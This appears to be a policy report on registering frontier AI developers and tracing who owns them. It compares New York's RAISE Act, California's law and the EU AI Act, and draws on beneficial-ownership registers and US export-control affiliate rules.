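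The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026. They argued that the Treasury had exempted 99.9 percent of the businesses Congress meant to cover, had not properly consulted the other two departments, and had given no chance to comment on the deletion of records that might include evidence of unsolved crimes (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule*, 2026). They also claim a breach of federal record-keeping rules and have asked the court to halt the deletion while the case proceeds, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. It is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting the records, and the exemptions stay in force for now.

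Much of the case will probably depend on whether "every company formed in the United States" can be a "class of entities". The term "class" has no stated size limit, which helps the Treasury. But Congress also wrote 23 careful exemptions, which would be strange if it had meant to let one official exempt almost everyone else.

A later administration could restore the duty to report by issuing another rule, but it could not restore deleted filings. States that oppose the act warned the Supreme Court that its full scope could "spring back to life", according to Thomson Reuters' *Corporate Transparency Act Challenges Still Pending as SCOTUS Term Wraps Up*. FinCEN estimated that companies had already incurred about 40 percent of the first year's expected costs, or roughly $9 billion, so many would pay twice if they had to file again. A model register has even more reason to keep old entries, because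 people may go on using a downloadable model long after its developer has closed. The law that creates the register should therefore set how long the registrar must keep them. New York's AI law requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years but sets no such period for the state's own records.

### A state law with borrowed definitions

New York's ownership law for limited liability companies (LLCs), the LLC Transparency Act, relied on the federal rules to define which companies had to report. When FinCEN narrowed the federal definition, the state law narrowed too. The legislature passed a bill in June 2025 to end this reliance, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 19 December (Morgan Lewis, *Governor’s Veto Limits NY LLC Transparency Act to Non-US LLCs*, 2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Governor Hochul Veto Keeps New York LLC Transparency Act Limited*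 quotes her explanation that the state had meant to collect reports similar to the federal ones without putting additional burdens on companies.

The law now covers only LLCs formed abroad and authorised to do business in New York. Such companies make up 0.04 percent of all LLCs in the United States, according to *Confirmation Hochul Veto Has Wrecked Key NYS Anti-Money-Laundering Law* (2026) by Reinvent Albany, a watchdog group that had supported the vetoed bill. The percentage is national, so New York's share may differ, but the order of magnitude is hardly in doubt.

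In the same month, Hochul signed the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law. The act has its own definitions of a frontier model, a developer and an affiliate, so a federal agency cannot narrow it by rewriting a definition. Agencies can still challenge the law directly, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that a presidential order directs them to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

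The RAISE Act borrows federal rules in one place, but more carefully than the LLC Transparency Act does. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act in 2026, a developer may satisfy the duty to report safety incidents by following a federal standard that the state office has designated as substantially equivalent or stricter. The office must withdraw the designation if this stops being true, and the developer must send the office copies of its federal reports. A similar clause in the LLC Transparency Act would have restored the state's own coverage when FinCEN narrowed its definition.

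### The tests for AI models

In both New York and California, coverage depends on the model, and a developer comes under the law once it begins training one that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. New York counts the compute used in later modifications as well as in the original run. Its amended act covers only models that are trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks, so a large model built only for biology would fall outside it. McKernon and colleagues had proposed a much lower compute threshold for such biology models.

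Both laws impose heavier duties on large frontier developers. A frontier developer is large if it "together with its affiliates" had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it.

The European Union's compute threshold is ten times lower. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The ten thousand chips that would need 116 days to reach the American threshold would reach this one in about 12. The provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, lacks the abilities that make a model systemically risky, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

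The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold of 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the act lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. This power to designate models makes the European threshold harder to evade than the American ones, because a provider that stays just under it can still be listed. However, the Commission can only designate models it knows about, so the power does little about systems that developers use privately.

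| | New York | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption |
| Company size | Heavier duties above $500 million, with affiliates | Heavier duties above $500 million, with affiliates | No revenue test |
| Academic exemption | Yes, for research at accredited New York institutions | No explicit exemption | Research models before release fall outside the act's definition |
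| Can officials add a model below the line? | No | No | Yes |

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, but only to the extent that they do academic research on AI. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power for research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California's law has no exemption for academic institutions. Neither law covers companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model, since they have not trained a frontier model.

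The New York exemptions are fairly narrow, as Open Ownership recommends. It also recommends that exempt bodies declare why they are exempt and where officials can find information about them, which New York does not require. The state will publish a list of large developers that have filed, but readers will not know whether a developer missing from it is small, exempt or breaking the law. A one-page notice from each exempt or smaller developer would remove this doubt and create little work, because so few organisations train models of this size.

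### A subsidiary with no revenue

Suppose a retail group with $30 billion in annual revenue sets up a subsidiary, Newlab, in January 2027. Newlab trains a model in New York with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it in October. Because Newlab did not exist in 2026, it had no revenue that year.

If the law counted only Newlab's own revenue, Newlab would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to publish a short report when it released the model and tell the state about any critical safety incident. It would not have to publish a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, report every three months on the risks of using the model internally, or file a disclosure statement. The act's main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so Newlab could not be fined under it for ignoring the duties it did have.

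The affiliate clause adds the parent's $30 billion, so Newlab becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts training. It then needs a current disclosure statement to develop the model in New York. Placing a holding company between the group and Newlab would not change this, because the definition covers control "through one or more intermediaries". Making Newlab a sister company under the same owner would not change it either. However, the clause depends on the registrar being able to trace and establish control, a term the act does not define.

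The clause has no effect if Newlab has no rich parent. Suppose its founders raise $4 billion from a dozen funds, none of which controls the company, and spend $1 billion of it on training. Newlab has no revenue and no affiliates to add, so the heavier duties do not apply. If it then earns $2 billion between October and December 2027, it counts as large only from 1 January 2028, because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A delay of a few months can span a whole model generation in a fast-moving market.

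The affiliate clause also covers revenue but not compute. If two related companies each carried out part of a training run, the registrar would need another basis for combining their compute. The act may supply one, because it defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". The state office could use its broad rulemaking power to settle the question by stating that affiliates' work on the same model counts as the work of one developer.

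### Why New York dropped its cost test

The RAISE Act as Hochul signed it in December 2025 would have covered the independent Newlab, because it defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models, whatever its revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Hochul signed it with a memorandum complaining that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and that she had agreed on changes with the legislature. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, a change that Morrison Foerster expects to make it easier for developers to comply in both states. The reason appears to have been consistency with California more than any finding that revenue indicates danger.

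The old test had a practical weakness because its result depended on the price of compute. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million chip-hours on chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second and average 40 percent of full speed. At a rental price of $2 an hour the run costs $139 million, enough to make its developer large, but at $1 an hour it costs only $69 million, which is not enough. The act priced compute at average US cloud rates when training began, as the developer reasonably assessed them, so it made no difference whether a developer owned or rented its chips. But a fall in those rates could put an identical later run below the threshold, and the state would have had to check each developer's estimate of the price.

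Revenue is easier for a registrar to check because companies already report it to tax authorities, and larger ones have their accounts audited. But it can still be the wrong measure, because the funds that paid for Newlab's chips would not appear in its revenue.

### What a threshold should measure

A compute threshold lets a registrar ask for a filing before training ends, when nobody can yet test what the model can do, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before the model exists. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross it and it begins to cover routine models, while better algorithms let powerful models fall below it. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 2026 could be matched with 10^25 in 2030, far below New York's line. Developers can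 also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it is in use, which a training threshold does not count.

A revenue threshold goes out of date more slowly. At 3 percent inflation, $500 million would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years, so the test would gradually cover smaller companies. Its main fault is that a developer that gives its model away may have very little revenue and so may not have to register. Revenue is still a sensible basis for deciding how heavy a developer's duties should be, because it shows who can afford the paperwork.

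Testing what a model can do best fits the purpose of a register. The EU does this in part, since exceeding its compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. A relative test keeps up with progress without amendment. However, a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2029, even if newer models are far more capable. A registrar that used a relative test for new entries would therefore need a separate rule to keep older models on the list. Capability tests also come late, and the developer usually runs them.

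*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that rules apply to companies rather than models. The trigger could be annual spending on AI research and development, for example $1 billion. The argument is that much of the danger comes from what a company does as a whole, including how it uses unreleased models and protects research secrets, and that a company-wide threshold would spare small firms that happen to train one large model. A $1 billion threshold would also cover the independent Newlab if its other research costs came on top of the $1 billion it spent on training.

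A company-wide test needs an affiliate clause at least as much as a revenue test does, since a group could otherwise avoid it by dividing its research budget among subsidiaries. Spending thresholds also become outdated as a billion dollars buys more compute each year, and companies have some freedom in deciding what to book as research. The bigger limitation for a registrar is that a list of companies does not show which models they have, as is already the case with New York's disclosure statement. A company-wide test works best for deciding who must file, with each filer required to list its models, released or not.

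These tests can be combined. Compute or research spending could each be enough to require a developer to register, with revenue deciding only how much it must do, and a power like the Commission's could add models that both thresholds miss. Most of the remaining risk lies in how officials can change the thresholds. From 2028 New York's AI office will recommend changes in an annual report, but the legislature has to enact them, which is slow. In the EU the Commission can amend the compute threshold itself, which is quicker, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change. The American ownership register lacked a comparable check, since the two officials who had to agree to the exemption served the same president as the Treasury Secretary. A model register's law could let officials adjust the numbers but require the legislature to approve any exemption for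 a whole class of developers.

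## Finding who controls a developer behind subsidiaries and shell companies

New York counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, so someone has to establish who controls the developer before the state can decide which duties apply. Company records usually name only the immediate shareholders, so the registrar has to trace ownership through each company until it reaches a person. The registrar also needs a rule for combining the ownership percentages at each step into a single figure. Some of the people in control may hold no shares, so tracing ownership may not identify them.

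### Adding up a chain of holdings

Suppose a person, A, owns 60 percent of company B, and B owns 30 percent of company C, which develops AI models. If the registrar multiplies the percentages, A holds 18 percent of C, which is A's share of C's dividends. If C pays out $100 million, B receives $30 million, and A's part of that is $18 million.

If the registrar follows control instead, A holds 30 percent of C. With 60 percent of B, A can choose B's directors, who decide how B votes its entire 30 percent stake in C. British law follows control, so a person with a majority stake in one company counts as holding everything that company holds in the next.

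At a threshold of 25 percent, A is therefore a beneficial owner of C only if the registrar follows control rather than multiplying ownership percentages. At 5 percent, A counts under both methods. A lower threshold makes the choice of method matter less, but the two methods can still give different results, as the table shows.

| Chain from A to C | Multiplying | Following control | Does A pass 25 percent? | Does A pass 5 percent? |
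|---|---|---|---|---|
| A owns 60% of B, which owns 30% of C | 18% | 30% | Only by control | Yes, by both |
| A owns 60% of B, which owns 8% of C | 4.8% | 8% | No | Only by control |
| A owns 60% of B, which owns 60% of D, which owns 60% of C | 21.6% | 60% | Only by control | Yes, by both |
| A owns 40% of B, which owns 100% of C | 40% | None | Only by multiplying | Only by multiplying |

Multiplying ownership stakes can miss a controlling owner when the chain is long. In the third row, A can dictate every decision in all three companies, yet A's calculated stake is below 25 percent. Following control can miss a large owner when nobody has a majority. In the last row, A receives two fifths of C's profits but is counted as having no stake in C.

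A registrar can calculate both figures and count anyone who passes the threshold on either. The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, comes close. Companies will multiply the percentages along each chain of ownership and add the results, and they will separately list anyone who has control. If A also owned 10 percent of C directly, the 18 percent would become 28 percent and A would pass the 25 percent threshold by ownership alone. The arithmetic is easy for a computer, but finding every link in the chain is hard. With a few dozen filers, a registrar of AI developers could ask each one for a chart of its whole group, showing the percentage of shares and of votes at every link.

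Suppose that five investors own 20 percent of C each. With a 25 percent threshold, C could truthfully report that nobody passes the ownership test. With a 5 percent threshold, all five count, but listing them does not show whether any of them act together. Three who had agreed to vote the same way would control 60 percent of C. British law treats each party to such an agreement as holding the combined stake, so each of the three would count as a 60 percent holder. New York's act might reach the same result through its clause on groups acting in concert. A registrar can apply either rule only if it has seen the shareholders' agreement.

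### Control without shares

A shareholder's portion of the votes can differ from their portion of the shares. If a founder keeps 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of those carries ten votes while the other 90 carry one, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53 percent. A company can also give a single share the right to appoint most of the directors, so that its holder controls the board while owning almost none of the company.

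A company can control another by contract without owning shares in it. Chinese law limits foreign ownership in parts of the internet business, so Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent each sell shares abroad in a Cayman Islands company that controls some of its Chinese operating companies by contract. Chinese citizens own those operating companies on paper, directly or through other firms, but the contracts give the Cayman company their profits and control over their decisions. The companies disclose these arrangements to investors, but a registrar who only multiplied shareholdings would conclude that the listed company had no connection with the operating companies.

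Loans are harder to judge. Some let the lender replace the management if the borrower breaks the terms, or convert the debt into shares, and a lender with such rights may have more power than a 20 percent shareholder. Most loan conditions, such as a ban on selling the main assets without consent, only protect the lender's money, so British guidance does not treat someone as a controller merely for being an ordinary lender, supplier or customer.

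A cloud company that owns a tenth of an AI developer and supplies nearly all of its chips could perhaps stop a training run by withdrawing them. Whether that amounts to control depends on the contract and on how quickly the developer could find chips elsewhere, and competent officials could disagree about it after reading the same contract.

A form should ask about specific rights rather than who "controls" the company. A developer can answer without legal doubt whether anyone may appoint or remove most of its directors, veto its budget, dismiss its chief executive or convert a loan into more than 5 percent of its shares. It can attach the documents that grant these rights, and the registrar then decides who has control. False answers are also easier to prove this way, because the contracts will contradict them.

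### Nominees

Every method of tracing starts from the names on the share register, so if one of those names is a nominee, the result will be wrong even if the registrar's calculations are correct. If Maria's lawyer holds her 60 percent of B in his own name, both methods identify him instead of her.

Most nominees have an innocent purpose. Stockbrokers hold shares for their customers, and a single nominee, Cede & Co., is the registered holder of most shares traded in the United States. A rule that treated every nominee as suspicious would be useless. The registrar needs to know which holders are nominees and whom they act for.

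In 2018 FATF and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, published *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership*, which used 106 cases from 34 jurisdictions to examine how people hide what they own. It sorted the methods into three groups: complicated structures, particularly ones that cross borders; people and instruments that obscure the link between an owner and an asset; and sham business activity, such as false loans and invoices. The second group includes nominees, professional intermediaries and bearer shares, which belong to whoever physically holds the certificate. The World Bank's earlier study of corruption cases found much the same kinds of vehicle. Both collections include only schemes that investigators had already uncovered, so they show which methods are used but are a poor guide to how common each one is.

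FATF's revised standard lets countries choose how to deal with nominees. They can require nominees to disclose their status and the person they act for to the company and the register, license nominees and keep the same information on record, or ban them. Licensing covers lawyers and company-formation agents who act as nominees for a living, but does little about a cousin or an employee who signs as a favour. A ban stops such a person only if somebody finds out about the arrangement.

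Tracing money is often a better way to find who controls a developer than reading its ownership documents, because somebody paid for the shares and somebody receives the dividends. A registrar of AI developers has an advantage over Companies House in this. A shell company with £100 of capital leaves almost no financial trail, but a developer that has spent $1 billion on training must have received the money from somewhere, usually through banks and with an auditor checking its accounts. A filing could list the developer's shareholders and every source of more than 5 percent of its funds since it was founded. If a listed owner of 30 percent contributed nothing and somebody not on the shareholder list contributed a third of the funds, the registrar could ask why.

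### New York's ownership list

New York chose a low threshold for its AI developers. The duty is in New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, section 1428 of that law, which forms part of the RAISE Act. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the office's running costs. The statement must contain:

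- every name under which the developer does business, its main address and the address of each office in New York;
- three contacts who can answer official inquiries;
- if the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held (owned by a small group), every person or entity that beneficially owns 5 percent or more of the developer, and every person who did so in the preceding five years;
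- if the ultimate parent is publicly traded, only those who own 50 percent or more.

Besides renewing every two years, the developer must file again when the model's ownership changes or other reported information changes materially. The section sets no number of days for this, whereas British companies have 14. Daily fines apply to missing or false statements.

For private firms, this is stricter than most ownership registers. The threshold is a fifth of the maximum that FATF allows, and the five-year history is unusual. That history would reveal an investor who sold shortly before the filing, perhaps to a buyer who would attract less scrutiny, and who might still have influence.

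The section's drafting is weaker. The list covers "persons or entities", so a developer could name just an investment fund or a holding company, although FATF's definition of a beneficial owner covers only human beings. The section does not define "beneficially own" or "interest". Federal securities law defines beneficial ownership broadly, as the power to vote or sell a share, whether through a contract or otherwise. If the state office adopted that meaning, A would appear on the list for C as well as B. The section also does not require developers to report how much each owner holds.

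A private subsidiary of a listed group is both a privately held developer and one with a publicly traded ultimate parent, so on a literal reading it has to file both lists. This would matter if a listed retailer owned 60 percent of Newlab, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, and a foreign fund owned the other 40 percent, because the 50 percent list would contain only the retailer. The same clause refers to "such owner" without having mentioned an owner, so it is somewhat unclear whose past shareholders belong in the five-year history. The office could settle both points in its rules.

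| Who owns the developer | Listed if it is private | Listed if it is publicly traded |
|---|---|---|
| Five investors with 20% each | All five | Nobody |
| A parent with 60%, a fund with 40% | Both | The parent |
| B with 30%, A with 60% of B, no other large holder | B, and probably A | Nobody |
| The founders' company with 52%, twelve funds with 4% each | The founders' company | The founders' company |

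In the last row, the twelve funds may have supplied nearly all the money. If one investment manager runs three of them, it controls 12 percent of the votes, and whether it has to be listed again depends on what "beneficially own" means.

A much higher threshold for public companies makes sense because US securities law already requires holders of more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose themselves, so the office can look them up. But the section's term "publicly traded" isn't limited to American exchanges, and some other exchanges require much less disclosure. Britain's register deals with this by approving particular markets.

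The public list of developers that have filed will leave out their contact details. The section neither requires the office to publish the owners nor forbids it. The New York State Senate's text of the act exempts safety-incident reports and internal risk assessments from the state's freedom of information law, but not ownership statements, so a journalist could request an ownership statement. Other exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, might still block the request.

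### Anthropic and OpenAI

The largest developers have unusual governance structures, which make them a good test of the list. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. According to Fortune's description of the filing that month, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

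If Anthropic's shares are trading when it files with New York, it has to list only owners with an interest of 50 percent or more. If "interest" means a share of the company's value, the list is likely to be empty, because the founders' single share is worth next to nothing. If it means votes, the list includes the founders' company, which holds 50.1 percent of them. Under either reading, the list leaves out the trust that elects most of the directors.

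The list also would not show changes among the founders. Under the filing, they keep control until the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, so four could leave without ending that control. The entity on New York's list would stay the same, so the developer could reasonably argue that no reported information had changed.

If Anthropic had stayed private, it would have had to disclose more, including any investor with a 5 percent stake now or in the previous five years. That list would have included FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, which held nearly 8 percent of Anthropic until its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024. Going public removes the obligation. Little information is lost in Anthropic's case, because its prospectus describes the trust and the founders' share in more detail than the state requires.

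When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received about 26 percent of the business and Microsoft about 27 percent. The foundation also received the right to appoint and remove the business's directors. Later share sales have probably changed the percentages. As long as OpenAI is private and both holders remain above 5 percent, New York's list will include both but won't show that only the foundation chooses the board. If OpenAI went public with a similar structure, the foundation would still appoint the directors but would drop off the list, because it owns well under half of the company.

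Some ownership chains, like the one that ends at the foundation, have no owner at the top. A non-profit has no shareholders, so an ownership percentage can't identify who controls it. The foundation's directors are in control, and at the time of the reorganisation nearly all of them also sat on the board of the business. A registrar who wanted a person's name would have to ask for the members of the governing body, much as FATF's guidance falls back on the senior manager.

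New York could fix much of this without a new statute, since the section lets the office decide what information the statement must contain. The office could ask every developer, listed or not, for the percentage of shares and votes behind each name, for anyone with the right to appoint or remove most of the directors, and for the people behind each entity. A listed developer might object that the legislature chose 50 percent deliberately and that the office cannot lower it through a form. That objection has some force against requiring a longer list of shareholders, but much less against asking who appoints the board, which the legislature did not address.

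### The Singapore subsidiaries

A company's ownership can be known and still make no legal difference. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it accuses of links to the Chinese military. Constantin (2026) emphasised in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that the sales were legal. The list mainly restricts what the Pentagon and its suppliers can buy, and US law had no general ban on selling AI services to the listed companies or their subsidiaries.

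According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*, OpenAI does not allow access from inside China but accepts some Chinese-owned companies in countries where it can monitor misuse. In June it cut off users affiliated with Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and reported the matter to the US government. Google said its terms forbid distillation, but conceded that sophisticated customers can get around geographic restrictions. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that companies based in China should not get the most advanced models, wherever they connect from.

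Anthropic already applies an ownership test, refusing Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, but it has admitted that the ban is difficult to enforce. In June it told Congress that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude model. Alibaba has not commented on the accusation. If Anthropic is right, its ownership test works only on customers who give their real names, and a seller also needs identity checks to catch those who use false ones.

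A registrar can learn very little about who controls a developer from a Singapore address alone. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both opened laboratories there over the past year while Tencent and other Chinese firms expanded, as Ang (2026) reported in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*. Treating every Singapore company as a front would mostly inconvenience legitimate companies.

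The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) compares AI controls with those on commercial spyware, where export controls on named firms and countries led vendors to set up subsidiaries elsewhere. It recommends extending ownership disclosure to resellers of AI services and their business customers. It also recommends tracking individuals, because founders and staff of restricted spyware firms often reappear at new companies. Requiring disclosure from every business customer would produce a vast number of filings and probably repeat the troubles of Companies House. Tracking individuals takes much less work for a register of developers, because each filing only has to name the directors and senior officers as well as the owners. The registrar can then notice when the same people return under a new company name.

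### The 50 percent rule in export control

In September 2025, the United States extended its formula for subsidiaries from financial sanctions to exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and others that it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled goods. Before the change, the restrictions covered a listed company's branches in its own country, but covered a separately incorporated subsidiary only if BIS listed it by name. In *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS explained that listed companies could create new foreign companies to escape the restrictions, and that it was spending a great deal of effort adding them to the list one at a time.

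Under the affiliates rule, the restrictions automatically cover any foreign company in which one or more listed entities together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a joint venture and another owns 25 percent, the venture is covered because their combined share is 55 percent, even if the two owners have had no contact with each other.

The rule also applies down a chain of ownership, because a company it covers counts as a restricted owner itself. If a listed company owns half of X and X owns half of Y, the rule covers both X and Y, although multiplying the two stakes would give the listed company only 25 percent of Y. If the listed company owns only 49 percent of X, the rule covers neither X nor anything below it. BIS kept the power to list such a company individually and asked the public whether the threshold should be lower.

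The export rule's treatment of doubtful cases is the part most worth copying. Exporters must treat a large minority stake or shared board members as a "red flag" and look further. An exporter that knows a listed company has a stake in its customer but cannot find out the size of the stake must resolve the question before shipping, apply for a licence or find an exemption that applies. Exporters are liable even for innocent breaches, so they have good reason to ask. Companies House, by contrast, accepted more than 300,000 declarations that a company had no owner to report. If New York's office treated a statement as incomplete when it did not identify a 20 percent holder, the developer would not have a "current" statement and could not lawfully operate its model in the state until it supplied the name.

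BIS acknowledged that the rule burdens exporters. The government's screening list no longer contains every restricted company, so exporters must research ownership or pay a vendor to do it, and private companies in some countries reveal very little. BIS thought the burden would be tolerable because exporters already do the same work for financial sanctions.

The Affiliates Rule has had little testing. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, six weeks after it took effect, as part of a trade deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). Even during those six weeks, a temporary licence covered some transactions. The Federal Register notice (2025) estimated that exporters would submit only 245 fewer licence applications during the year, but this excludes the much larger job of screening customers. The same notice provided for the rule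 to return automatically on 10 November 2026.

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) postponed the return of the expanded end-user controls until 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the postponement to the trade truce. The older test therefore still applies in early December 2026, so a separately incorporated subsidiary is outside the Entity List unless BIS has named it. BIS did not claim in either suspension notice that tracing ownership had proved unworkable.

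Even if the rule returns, it will not by itself stop sales like those in Singapore. It covers the Entity List, a list of military end users and some parties under financial sanctions, but not the 1260H list. Congress or BIS would also have to require a licence for access to a finished model.

Advanced chips are already subject to a different test. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer itself is located. On 19 November 2026, BIS began applying the same test to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.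 So a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba needs a licence to buy the chips, but may not need one to buy access to a model that runs on them.

The headquarters test is simple, and it catches groups whose top company is incorporated somewhere neutral, as Alibaba's is in the Cayman Islands. But it works only if the developer has an ultimate parent, and a developer headquartered in Singapore and owned by five Chinese funds with 20 percent each has none. The affiliates rule would catch that developer if at least three of the funds were on the Entity List, but it would miss a wholly owned subsidiary of a Chinese company that was not on the list. A register can hold the facts for both tests if its form asks for the headquarters of the ultimate parent, or a statement that there is none, and for all owners above 5 percent.

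## Training or incorporating in another country

A country can normally require companies formed under its own law to register, but it can require this of foreign companies only for something they do on its territory. Britain's ownership register of 2016 covered British companies, so a company formed in the British Virgin Islands could buy a house in London and the land records would show only the company's name. Officials who wanted to know who owned the company had to ask the islands' authorities.

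An AI developer can move its work abroad more easily than a landlord can. It can rent chips in another country, send its training data there and bring back the finished model as a file. The main remedy is to base the registration duty on something that has to be inside the country, such as land, customers or staff.

### How the place of training can limit a law

A British copyright case shows the difficulty of applying national law to training done abroad. Getty Images, a photograph agency, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the High Court for allegedly copying millions of its photographs to train the model. British copyright law covers copying within the United Kingdom, and Stability had rented its chips in American data centres. Getty had no evidence that any of the training took place in Britain, so it dropped the claim near the end of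 the trial in June 2025.

Getty also argued that the model was an illegal import. British law forbids importing an article if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. In November 2025 the judge accepted that an electronic file could count as an article, but held that the model was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim about watermarks. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal the import ruling.

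A registration law that applied only to training in Britain could have missed Stability's model, even though the company was British and based in London. The import rule did apply to a model trained abroad, and Getty's argument failed on a question specific to copyright, which was what the weights contain. A registrar would only need to establish whether someone had made the model available in the country.

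Many developers train abroad for ordinary reasons, such as cheaper electricity or a shortage of chips at home. OpenAI announced data-centre projects in the United Arab Emirates and Norway in 2025. Chinese companies also train abroad because US export controls keep them from buying the best chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres leased from operators outside China.

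US export law had covered shipping chips but had few rules on renting time on them. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned data centres that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer's model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access explicitly under export control. BIS began to require licences for large rentals to Chinese companies in November.

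Chip export licensing by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does little for a model registrar. A Canadian or Japanese developer can rent the same chips without a licence, so BIS receives no application from that developer. Federal law also keeps licence applications confidential, so New York's AI office could not simply read them.

### Britain's register of foreign landowners

Land is well suited to carrying a legal duty, because nobody can move it abroad and a buyer in Britain needs a land registry to record the purchase. In 2016 the British government promised a register of foreign companies that own land, then delayed it for years. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 revived the plan. Ministers introduced the bill on 1 March, and it became law about two weeks later. Companies House built the register in 109 working days, according to the International Bar Association's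 *UK government consults on access to trust data amid allegations of ‘gaps’*, and opened it on 1 August 2022.

A foreign company must now register and name its beneficial owners before it can obtain legal title to land. Companies that had bought land in England and Wales since January 1999 had until 31 January 2023 to do the same. The register uses the 25 percent threshold that applies to British companies. A regulated professional, such as a lawyer, must verify the information, and the company must update it every year.

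The law also dealt with owners who might sell before the deadline. A company that disposed of land after 28 February 2022 still had to report its owners, even though the register did not open until August. A model register could likewise cover models that developers trained before the government announced the law. The EU also covers existing models, but gives providers of general-purpose models that were on its market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

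### What the register missed

*Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) compared the register with the land records for England and Wales a year after the register opened. Foreign entities held 152,000 properties there. For 71 percent of them, essential information about the beneficial owners was missing or closed to the public.

Some companies had not registered. The researchers found 5,500 foreign owners in the land records with no match in the register. They subtracted those that had acquired their land before 1999, those that had since sold it, and those that their software had probably failed to match. That left between 3,400 and 4,900 entities that appeared to be breaking the law, or 12 to 17 percent of all foreign entities with land in England and Wales.

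Most of the other gaps involved companies that had registered:

- About 10 percent of entities named no beneficial owner. The professional who verified the filing had to check the identity of any owner it named, but did not have to check a statement that there was none.
- At least 27 percent were part of a trust structure, and the law kept information about trusts from the public. Where the foreign company was itself the trustee, it did not have to give Companies House the trust's details, and for about 17,000 properties no government body received them.
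- About 34 percent named another company as an owner, on the assumption that the people behind it appeared in some other record.

The government objected to the 71 percent figure. It said the register was meant to reveal who owned the foreign company rather than who benefited from the property, and that officials could see trust information the public could not. Advani and colleagues recalculated on that basis and still found essential information missing for 38 percent of the entities. The government's reading fits the wording of the law, but ministers had promised to reveal the owners of British property, who may not be the company's owners when a trust is involved.

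The researchers also had trouble matching the records because the land registry and Companies House shared no identification number. They could match only by company name, which might be mistyped in one of the two. They checked 100 unmatched owners by hand and found that 13 had registered. Parliament has since required companies to give Companies House the official number of each property they hold, but the government planned to keep those numbers off the public register. Advani and colleagues objected that the land registry already published them.

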